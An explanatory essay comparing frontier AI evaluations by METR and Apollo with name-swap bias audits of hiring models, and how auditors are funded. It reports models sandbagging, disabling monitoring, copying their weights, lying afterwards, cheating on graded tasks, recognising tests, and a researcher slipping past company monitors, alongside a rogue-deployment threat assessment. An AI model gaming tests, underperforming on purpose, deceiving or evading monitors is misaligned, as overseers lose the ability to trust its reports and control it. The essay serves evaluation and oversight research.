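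Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, which is a serious error in an evaluation. Even the choice of testing software can affect the result. In January 2026 METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither program was meant to limit a model's performance, but METR (2026) compared them on the same tasks and found that two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria. GPT-4o could handle tasks of about nine minutes with Vivaria and about six with Inspect.

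Some models also refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. So in 2026 OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the one it planned to release. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR tested GPT-5, it used AI to read the model's reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded that sandbagging was unlikely, though the same review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether anything in its process could make the results misleading, but this check depends on the company's honesty.

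Evaluators compare the results with human performance, because a pass rate of 60% means little unless one knows how hard the tasks are. They then compare the score with a threshold, a level of ability at which a company has promised to take stronger precautions. The four-fifths rule sets a numerical threshold that anyone with the counts can check, whereas thresholds for frontier models are often descriptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement at roughly the point where AI research becomes fully automatic. No test measures that directly, so someone has to judge whether a score comes near it. METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the threshold, but its own measurement had failed, so it relied on other test scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

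The final claim is usually that the model lacks an ability needed to cause the harm. This is a good argument because it holds whatever the model's goals are and whoever is using it, but it weakens as models become more capable. Once a model has the ability, evaluators must instead argue that it wouldn't use the ability to cause harm, or that the company would catch the harmful use in time, and both claims are much harder to test.

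### Measuring ability in human time

METR's time horizons are part of the scoring step. Kwa and colleagues define a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. To measure how long each one takes, they hired professionals with about five years of experience on average and recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. For 21 tasks with no recorded attempts, they estimated the time themselves. They then ran each model about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve to the results.

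The curve uses log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance, and positive log-odds mean better than even. Kwa and colleagues' formula is

log-odds of success = β × (log *h* − log *t*)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a number that shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and β that best match the model's successes and failures.

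If the fit for some model gives log-odds of 6 − log₂(*t*), where *t* is the task's length in minutes, each doubling of *t* lowers the log-odds by one.

| Time the task takes a person | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 4 | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | −1 | 27% |
| 256 minutes | −2 | 12% |

The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds, 6 − log₂(*t*), are zero. This gives log₂(*t*) = 6, so the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. For the 80% horizon, the odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Setting 6 − log₂(*t*) equal to 1.39 gives log₂(*t*) = 4.61, so the 80% horizon is a little under 25 minutes.

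In this example the 80% horizon is about 2.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter for real models, so real curves are flatter. With a β of 0.6, a model with the same 64-minute horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 13 minutes. Someone who wants to rely on a model has to look at tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon, or one at a lower success rate, may matter more to someone worried about misuse, because an attacker can often try again.

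GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Between those releases, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, which they thought might be enough for a model to do great economic good or catastrophic harm. They estimated that models would reach it around mid-2029, but noted that growth had looked faster since 2024 and that the date could be much earlier.

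The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Models usually finish several times faster, so the horizon is not the time a model can work by itself, as people often assume. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

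The human times also come from people new to the problem. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. So a two-hour horizon means work that would take a new freelancer two hours, which an experienced employee might do in minutes.

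The growth trend is more reliable than any single estimate. If the task set contains easy problems, the estimates rise for all models together and the growth rate stays much the same. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% once the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed.

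The unit may be uneven, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A straight line on the chart can hide periods when models improved much more or less than it suggests.

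### Where the measurement stops working

By early 2026 models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. In January METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. On the new set the horizon had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

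Claude Opus 4.6 followed within three months, with a horizon of about 12 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought that much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She works at METR, yet she didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that it fails. A model that passes nearly everything leaves only a few of these, so a little luck on them can move the estimate by many hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

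Cheating made the measurement even less reliable. METR considers it cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the problem. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the result depended almost entirely on how staff scored those runs. If they counted the runs as failures, the usual practice, the horizon was about 11 hours. If they counted them as successes, it was more than 270 hours. If they left them out, it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

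None of the three ways to handle runs in which the model cheated is clearly right. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so scoring the run as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving such runs out removes much of the evidence on the longest tasks. METR declined to treat any of the figures as a robust measurement.

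In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach one month around the middle of 2027, about two years earlier than Kwa and colleagues' central estimate.

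The models did badly on the new tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

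*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's chart with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This is a stronger argument against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, because METR never claimed to cover messy work inside a company. But companies and governments use such charts to guess when AI will be able to run its own research, and a gap this large makes the guess very uncertain.

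The gap is less reassuring for other threats. Models are strongest at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as breaking into a network, so a model that can't plan a research programme could still be a dangerous hacker.

### Would the model do it?

Apollo Research concentrates on what a model tends to do with its abilities, which ability tests don't measure. Its main subject is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal that its developers or users don't share. Its best-known study is *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024).

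Apollo's scenarios test whether a model will act dishonestly to protect a goal. The researchers give the model a goal and an ordinary job in a simulated workplace, with files to read and tools to use. As it works, the model learns that the goal is at risk, for instance because the developers want something different or plan to replace the model. The scenario also contains some dishonest way to protect the goal. Because none of it is real, the model can do no damage, and the researchers can run the scenario many times and count how often the model acts dishonestly.

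The researchers check the log of the model's commands and count a run as positive if the model took the dishonest action. They also read the model's written reasoning to tell scheming from a mistake, since a confused model might delete the wrong file. In many positive runs, the model openly described the deception in its reasoning.

Apollo tested six models in six kinds of scenario, and all but GPT-4o schemed in at least one. The rates were mostly low. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that in Apollo's tests, o1 tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5% of runs, tried to copy what it took to be its own weights in 2%, and altered data to favour its goal in 19%. When the researchers questioned o1 after it had schemed, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers.

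In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read documents saying that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it did too well at arithmetic, and then took an arithmetic test. It got 34% right, compared with 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well. This shows that a model from 2024 could sandbag (deliberately underperform) when it had a motive, so evaluators trying to elicit a model's full capabilities can't take a low score at face value.

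The rates' relevance to ordinary use is disputed. In most runs, the instructions told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, and critics object that a model that does so is only following instructions. Apollo also saw scheming without that instruction, but rarely. The sensible reading is the one in the paper's title, that the models were capable of scheming. A 5% rate in a scenario built to provoke a behaviour doesn't show how often it happens elsewhere, and the true rate could be higher if the scenarios miss the situations most likely to cause it.

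In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), Apollo and OpenAI tested whether training could remove the behaviour. They trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. In tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

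However, the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it may be the most serious threat to tests of a model's inclinations, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. To check, the researchers altered the models' reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they added such thoughts. Awareness therefore explained some of the improvement, though the researchers couldn't say how much.

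Evaluation awareness has since become a bigger problem. Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025 and found much less deception than in Claude Opus 4.1. But Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 58% of scenarios, against 22% for Opus 4.1, and Apollo couldn't rule out that this awareness had lowered the deception rate. In early 2026, Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no flagrant misbehaviour but a great deal of evaluation awareness. It gave no formal assessment because it didn't think its tests would provide much evidence either way. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

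These counts include only what a model writes down. If a model recognised a test but left that out of its written reasoning, it would look honest to the evaluator. Evaluators therefore ask companies not to train models on how their reasoning looks, because such training could teach a model to hide its thoughts.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. It counted this partly as good news, because a company that notices small misconduct would probably notice worse. If later models showed far less misconduct, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. A critic could reply that no test result can then reassure anyone, because even good behaviour is suspicious. METR's answer is that the evidence has to come from the company's own systems and records of what its models do at work, rather than from tests before release.

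### From single models to whole companies

Until recently, METR's evaluations examined one model at a time, usually around its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists them, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. This schedule suits risks from customers, who can't misuse a model before they have it, but it is less suited to loss of control. A developer's own staff may use a new model for months before release and give it access to the company's code and computers, and some models are never released.

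METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed companies instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information on how their staff used and monitored AI agents. METR asked whether these agents could have started a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or approval. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

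To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of what the agents did at work, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It found that the agents could finish software projects that take an expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

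The evidence on motive came mostly from real incidents, some reported publicly and some disclosed privately by the companies, and from cheating in METR's own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gave little weight to benchmarks of models' inclinations or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, the kind of evidence Apollo's scenarios provide. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

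A model's opportunity to misbehave depended on the companies' safeguards. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read the reasoning had a good chance of catching a model that was planning to misbehave. Monitors had already caught many cases of bad behaviour, though their quality varied. To test the monitors further, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But a model would have had to plan in reasoning that the monitors could read, and METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes.

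METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The conclusion rests on much broader evidence than a test of a single model, and each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. Incidents during real work are harder to dismiss as role-play than behavior in staged scenarios, and studying the safeguards is still useful if the capability tests underestimated the model. But METR could use only incidents that someone had noticed, so it would miss any that an agent had successfully concealed. Much of the other evidence came from the companies, which could redact what they had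 supplied and withdraw at any time without public notice. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so readers can't tell whether one was much less safe than the others.

METR called the exercise a pilot and ran a second between August and October 2026. It now recommends that developers supply evidence on incidents involving their own agents, whether an agent could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up their research. In November 2026 METR estimated that progress on benchmarks at Anthropic had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase but had no decisive evidence. To settle the question, an evaluator would need to examine the company itself, including how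 its researchers spend their time and what else had changed over the year, such as the number of staff or the supply of computing power.

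## What would each tradition find in the same system?

Suppose a recruitment agency uses GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than OpenAI's flagship, to rank job applicants. In 2026 outside researchers tested Terra for racial bias in hiring, and OpenAI tested whether it could help cause a catastrophe. The two sets of results hardly overlap.

### Swapping the names

An accountability auditor would take résumés like those the agency receives, change only the names, and compare whom the model selects. This is Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with a model in place of the employer, and it is now cheap enough to repeat tens of thousands of times.

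Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

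In most pairs, both candidates got the same answer, so the evidence comes from the pairs where the answers differed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, selected only the white-named candidate for interview in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Across all 24,024 pairs, the interview rate was therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, higher for white-named candidates. If race made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly. McNemar's test, the usual check for paired data, gives (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ 1,396, or about 186, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

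Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results disappear after a correction for testing so many models. The results for gender were similar, with GPT-3.5 Turbo favouring men and most later models favouring women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, when developers teach a model how to behave, first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their evidence for the old bias comes from a single model.

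Whether a gap of 2.12 percentage points would break the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. If the tool picks 10% of white applicants and 7.88% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.79 and the tool fails. If it picks 50% and 47.88%, the ratio is 0.96 and it passes.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including Terra, with 40,726 requests on hiring, lending and medical triage. For hiring, they put 40 names on each of 12 invented résumés and asked the models to rate each applicant from 1 to 5, decide whether to shortlist them, and rank applicants in groups of four. They wanted to know whether hiring would show the same pattern as Martin Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid, in which models favoured minority claimants when rating them singly but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

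Ranking was awkward to test because the models always declared a tie when given one résumé under four names. They also tied four copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence about race in particular. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by grouping résumés of different quality, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. They found no racial gap in these rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons across the three fields was significant after correction. Terra rated Black-named applicants very slightly higher when it saw them one at a time, but showed no preference when ranking.

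Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 of a place on average. This was larger than any effect of race or gender in the same rankings, although the difference could be due to chance. The agency could reduce the effect of list order by ranking the applicants several times and shuffling the list each time.

The study doesn't show that the agency's own tool is fair. Vohra and Ravikiran used very short instructions, and Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that realistic ones can bring bias back. Their models looked fair in a simple test. When the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Every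 version of the instructions also told the model not to discriminate.

An agency might also have the model summarise each résumé for someone else to judge. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analysed nearly a million such summaries from four models. The facts stayed much the same when the candidate's name changed, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made outcomes unstable in both directions rather than consistently disadvantaging one group. The researchers warn that a conventional fairness audit might miss this instability.

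All four studies tested models that a hiring product might use, not a product that an employer had bought. The auditor of our agency would still need the agency's actual instructions, its applicants and a record of what its recruiters do with the ranking.

### What a frontier evaluator would ask

A frontier evaluator would first discard the agency's instructions. They would want access to Terra with tools and without refusals, as METR had with Sol, to find out whether the model could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon.

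OpenAI treats Terra as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and has added safeguards for both High areas, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The same model showed no detectable racial preference when ranking résumés, and neither finding could have been guessed from the other. Claude Sonnet 5, another model in the hiring study, poses "very low alignment risk" according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), though more than earlier Sonnet models did.

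These are the developers' own assessments. As of September 2026, METR had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the same family, but not of Terra. This is a reasonable use of a small staff, since a dangerous ability should appear first in the strongest model. METR focused on Sol's abilities rather than its inclinations because it considers ability the main current limit on catastrophic loss of control. It still recorded behavior that no hiring audit would have revealed. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

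METR would not be interested in a system that ranks résumés, however many it ranked. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could solve them at the same time. By the same reasoning, ranking a million applicants is a few minutes' work repeated, and it gives little evidence of whether a model can carry out a long and difficult plan. It also gives nobody a new means of causing mass harm. The number of applicants does matter to an accountability auditor, because each one may lose a chance of a job.

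The frontier evaluator might become interested if the agency also let the model run its email and computer systems, since the model could then do things nobody had asked for. The accountability auditor has no reason to check whether Terra can write attack code, because the agency never asks it to.

### A gap between groups or a single success

An auditor can learn almost nothing from one pair of résumés. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names overall, but 443 pairs went the other way, and an auditor who saw only one of those would have concluded the opposite. This kind of bias is a pattern across many decisions, and the auditor has to estimate its size.

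In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a single genuine success can be enough to cause concern. A model that writes a working attack on a bank's network once in 100 attempts performs poorly on average, but an attacker needs only one success. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, in 100 attempts, and 95% in 300. Some frontier evaluations do rely on success rates, as METR's time horizons do. Evaluators also need to check that a success is genuine, because Sol's copied answer would have looked like one to an evaluator who read only the score.

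The two groups also need to put different amounts of effort into the test. Frontier evaluators work at elicitation because a determined attacker would do the same. If a bias auditor tried hundreds of prompts until one produced a large racial gap, that would prove that the model can discriminate, but the agency could fairly answer that it has never used that prompt. An auditor of the agency's tool should copy its settings, including the bad ones. Vohra and Ravikiran switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, which a frontier evaluator would rarely do because it makes models less capable. When they switched it on for two models, the small advantage for Black names in the ratings almost vanished, so an agency that uses reasoning might see a different result from one that doesn't.

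Name-swapping audits only partly fit the common description of bias auditing as the study of past harms and frontier AI evaluation as the study of possible ones. Their applicants are fictitious, so nobody loses a job, but the auditor needs little inference to get from the test to the harm because the model treats real and invented applicants the same way. Records of real decisions would bring the auditor closer to the harm but make its cause harder to identify. Gupta (2025), in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, makes this criticism of the selection rates that New York City requires employers to report, which don't account for differences between applicants such as education.

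Frontier evaluators must infer much more than hiring auditors do to connect a test result to a harm. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it measured the model's time horizon on software tasks and projected it six months ahead, using an aggressive assumption about growth. It concluded that further development would pose a low risk of the catastrophes it was concerned with, but said it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend. A hiring auditor who doubts a result can test more résumés, but running more software tasks won't show METR whether they are a good guide to catastrophe, because direct evidence would require a catastrophe to occur.

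### When a test finds nothing

Both kinds of test often find no problem, and the reader then needs to know how large a problem the test could have missed. If a system fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a test records no failures, the highest rate still plausible with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of very nearly 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

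| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If an auditor gives the agency's tool 300 pairs of résumés and it treats both candidates in every pair the same, the true rate of split decisions could still be as high as 1%, and the gap between the races can't be larger than that rate. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment at 108 large American companies in which human employers favoured white applicants by 1.6 points. Many people would accept a tool that is probably at least somewhat less biased than those employers, particularly if a recruiter reviews the rejections.

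If an AI agent never tries to disable the software that monitors it in 300 tests, the limit is again 1%. But a company might run such an agent a million times a month, and one successful attempt could be disastrous. Getting the limit down to one in a million would take three million clean trials. Even those would be weak evidence if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests, since the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Partly because of the number of trials needed, METR reports the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, but not 99%. METR says that a 99% figure would require many more tasks, and that a few faulty ones could distort it.

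The same limit applies when the evaluator tests for an ability. A model that fails 300 times to write a working attack could still have a 1% success rate, which would give an attacker who keeps trying a good chance of getting one that works. Clear failure at an easier step that the harm requires is therefore better evidence of inability than a count of failed attacks.

Hiring audits rarely produce a perfect run, so their null results usually mean that any gap was too small to distinguish from chance, a result that a small, noisy study can easily reach. Vohra and Ravikiran guarded against this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap as large as a margin chosen beforehand. They chose 0.067 of a place in the ranking, the largest gap in Lukk's study. Their first sample was too small to exclude a gap of that size, but after adding 12,000 more places in rankings,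 they could exclude any gap in hiring above 0.052. For lending and triage, the smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 of a place, so they could have missed a gap as large as Lukk's.

They also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to see whether their method would find them. It recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50, but gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 didn't stand out from the noise, and the disputed gaps were about that size. A frontier evaluator could run a similar check with a model known to have a dangerous ability and trained to conceal it. If the usual methods failed to bring the ability out, the evaluator's other null results would deserve less trust.

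A model can have no average racial gap and still treat individual applicants arbitrarily. In the study by Gao and colleagues, each of the four newer models with no clear racial gap gave different answers to the two candidates in at least 2.3% of pairs. The differences in one direction roughly cancelled those in the other. An auditor comparing selection rates would pass these models, although some applicants would have got an interview under a different name.

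### What both kinds of test depend on

Both groups have to worry about whether a test measures what they think it does. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions in a side experiment, the models appeared biased against Black-named applicants, rating them 3.01 on average against 3.43 for white-named ones. But the researchers had mistakenly assigned the Black names to weaker résumés, which had scored 2.96 against 3.39 under the original wording too. When they reassigned the names so that each résumé had the same mix, the gap vanished. They published the mistake, but a less careful team could have reported a serious bias that didn't exist.

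Evaluation awareness affects hiring audits as well as Apollo's tests of scheming. When asked an open question about the purpose of the requests with identical résumés, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the disguised groups. But when Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised groups and 74% of control groups with no racial difference. Frontier evaluators who report how often a model recognises a test should also report how they measured this.

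An evaluator's access also affects what they can learn. Karvonen and Marks read the reasoning that models wrote before their hiring decisions and found neutral-sounding justifications for demonstrably biased decisions. That should concern frontier evaluators, who rely heavily on written reasoning to detect scheming. Karvonen and Marks then averaged the models' internal activity on examples signalling each race, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represented race. While the models judged résumés, they moved the activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, and did the same for gender. Gaps between groups usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. This method requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor couldn't try it on Terra.

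Neither tradition has settled standards for its audits. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing fixed standards can do harm, because inconsistent ones multiply and soon go out of date. They prefer a permanent board that keeps revising the standards, as other industries have. Their argument is stronger for frontier evaluation, where models outgrew METR's tasks within about a year. In hiring, an auditor can still apply the decades-old four-fifths rule to a language model, though the rule has other faults.

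A more modest proposal is to agree on what every report should disclose. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist, drawn up after a review of 25 works from both traditions, including the papers by Birhane and colleagues and by Shevlane and colleagues. It has six items: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. For each item, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

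The two tests described above could both fill in such a card.

| | Vohra and Ravikiran on Terra and four other models | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Two researchers, one of them an Amazon employee working outside his job | Staff of a nonprofit |
| What | Whether a name changes ratings, decisions and rankings | Whether the model could fully automate AI research |
| How | Matched applications with minimal instructions, reasoning mostly off | Software tasks with tools, and three ways of counting cheating |
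| Access | The models' ordinary interfaces | Final and "railfree" versions, unedited reasoning, answers from OpenAI |
| Selection and pay | Google supplied credit for the tests of its own model | No payment, but a non-disclosure agreement |
| Review | Code and raw responses released for others to check | OpenAI approved the text before publication |

The card makes it easy to compare the conditions of the two tests, but a gap of 0.05 of a place and a time horizon of 11 hours still aren't comparable.

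Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems, written by developers and outside evaluators, from 0 to 2 on each topic. The average was 1.25 for describing what was tested, 0.35 for access, and 0.15 for how auditors were selected and paid. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report could get full marks if its writers disclosed that there was no outside review and explained why. The study scored no bias audits, so it can't show which tradition reports better, though the pymetrics audit, with its published contract and budget, would probably have scored well on pay.

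None of the 20 reports stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model or a change in how people use it. The agency would need this information for any audit of its ranking tool, because a new version of Terra or a few extra lines of instructions could change whom the tool recommends.

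## Who are the clients, and who pays?

Staufer and colleagues found that reports on frontier systems rarely explain how the auditors were selected and paid. This matters because whoever pays for an audit can often decide what it covers and whether the auditor gets more work. Accountability auditors rely on foundation grants, university salaries and clients' fees. Frontier evaluators rely more on private donors and free use of the companies' models, and some now charge the companies a fee.

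### Grants and clients in bias auditing

The Ford, MacArthur, Sloan, Rockefeller and Mozilla foundations and individual donors have funded the Algorithmic Justice League's projects. None of these foundations sells face-recognition software, so they have no sales to lose from an embarrassing result. They can still affect the work by choosing which projects to support.

The League has also worked with a company it was testing. In 2021, the League and ORCAA audited Olay's skin-analysis tool as part of an Olay campaign called Decode the Bias. Olay also paid for 1,000 girls to attend coding camps run by Black Girls Code. The League chose Olay because the company had its customers' consent to use their selfies and skin data. The auditors published an unflattering result, so Olay's involvement doesn't seem to have softened it. But a brand that volunteers for an audit has probably decided it can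 accept a bad result, and the companies that most need testing are less likely to volunteer.

ORCAA earns its income from clients, which include companies of all sizes, public agencies and attorneys general. These clients want different things from an audit. An attorney general who suspects a lender of discrimination wants an expert who will look hard for it. A software vendor usually wants a report it can show to customers, as when HireVue, a video-interview company, had ORCAA audit one of its tools.

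Some of the demand comes from regulation. ORCAA sells the bias audit that New York City requires, both to employers and to the vendors of their hiring tools. With the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, it also helps makers of health software meet a federal reporting rule from December 2023, by preparing the documents or reviewing the companies' drafts.

ORCAA also sells advice and training, and designs what it calls "cockpits", sets of indicators that show a client how its system is behaving. Accountants have learned to be wary of combining advice with auditing. When Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. The next year Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling them many kinds of consulting. New York's rules disqualify an auditor who helped to develop the hiring tool, but no such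 rule covers most algorithm audits, so a consultancy could later audit bias checks that it had designed for a client.

University researchers are freer, because their salaries don't depend on the outcome of any one audit. Public agencies and foundations often pay for their projects. Several of ORCAA's affiliates have had such support, including the computer scientist Emma Pierson, who has held a National Science Foundation award, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who re-audited the *Gender Shades* companies and has been a Mozilla fellow. One person can therefore do public-interest research on a grant and also advise a firm that audits for a fee. A company can also fund a university audit of its own system, as pymetrics did.

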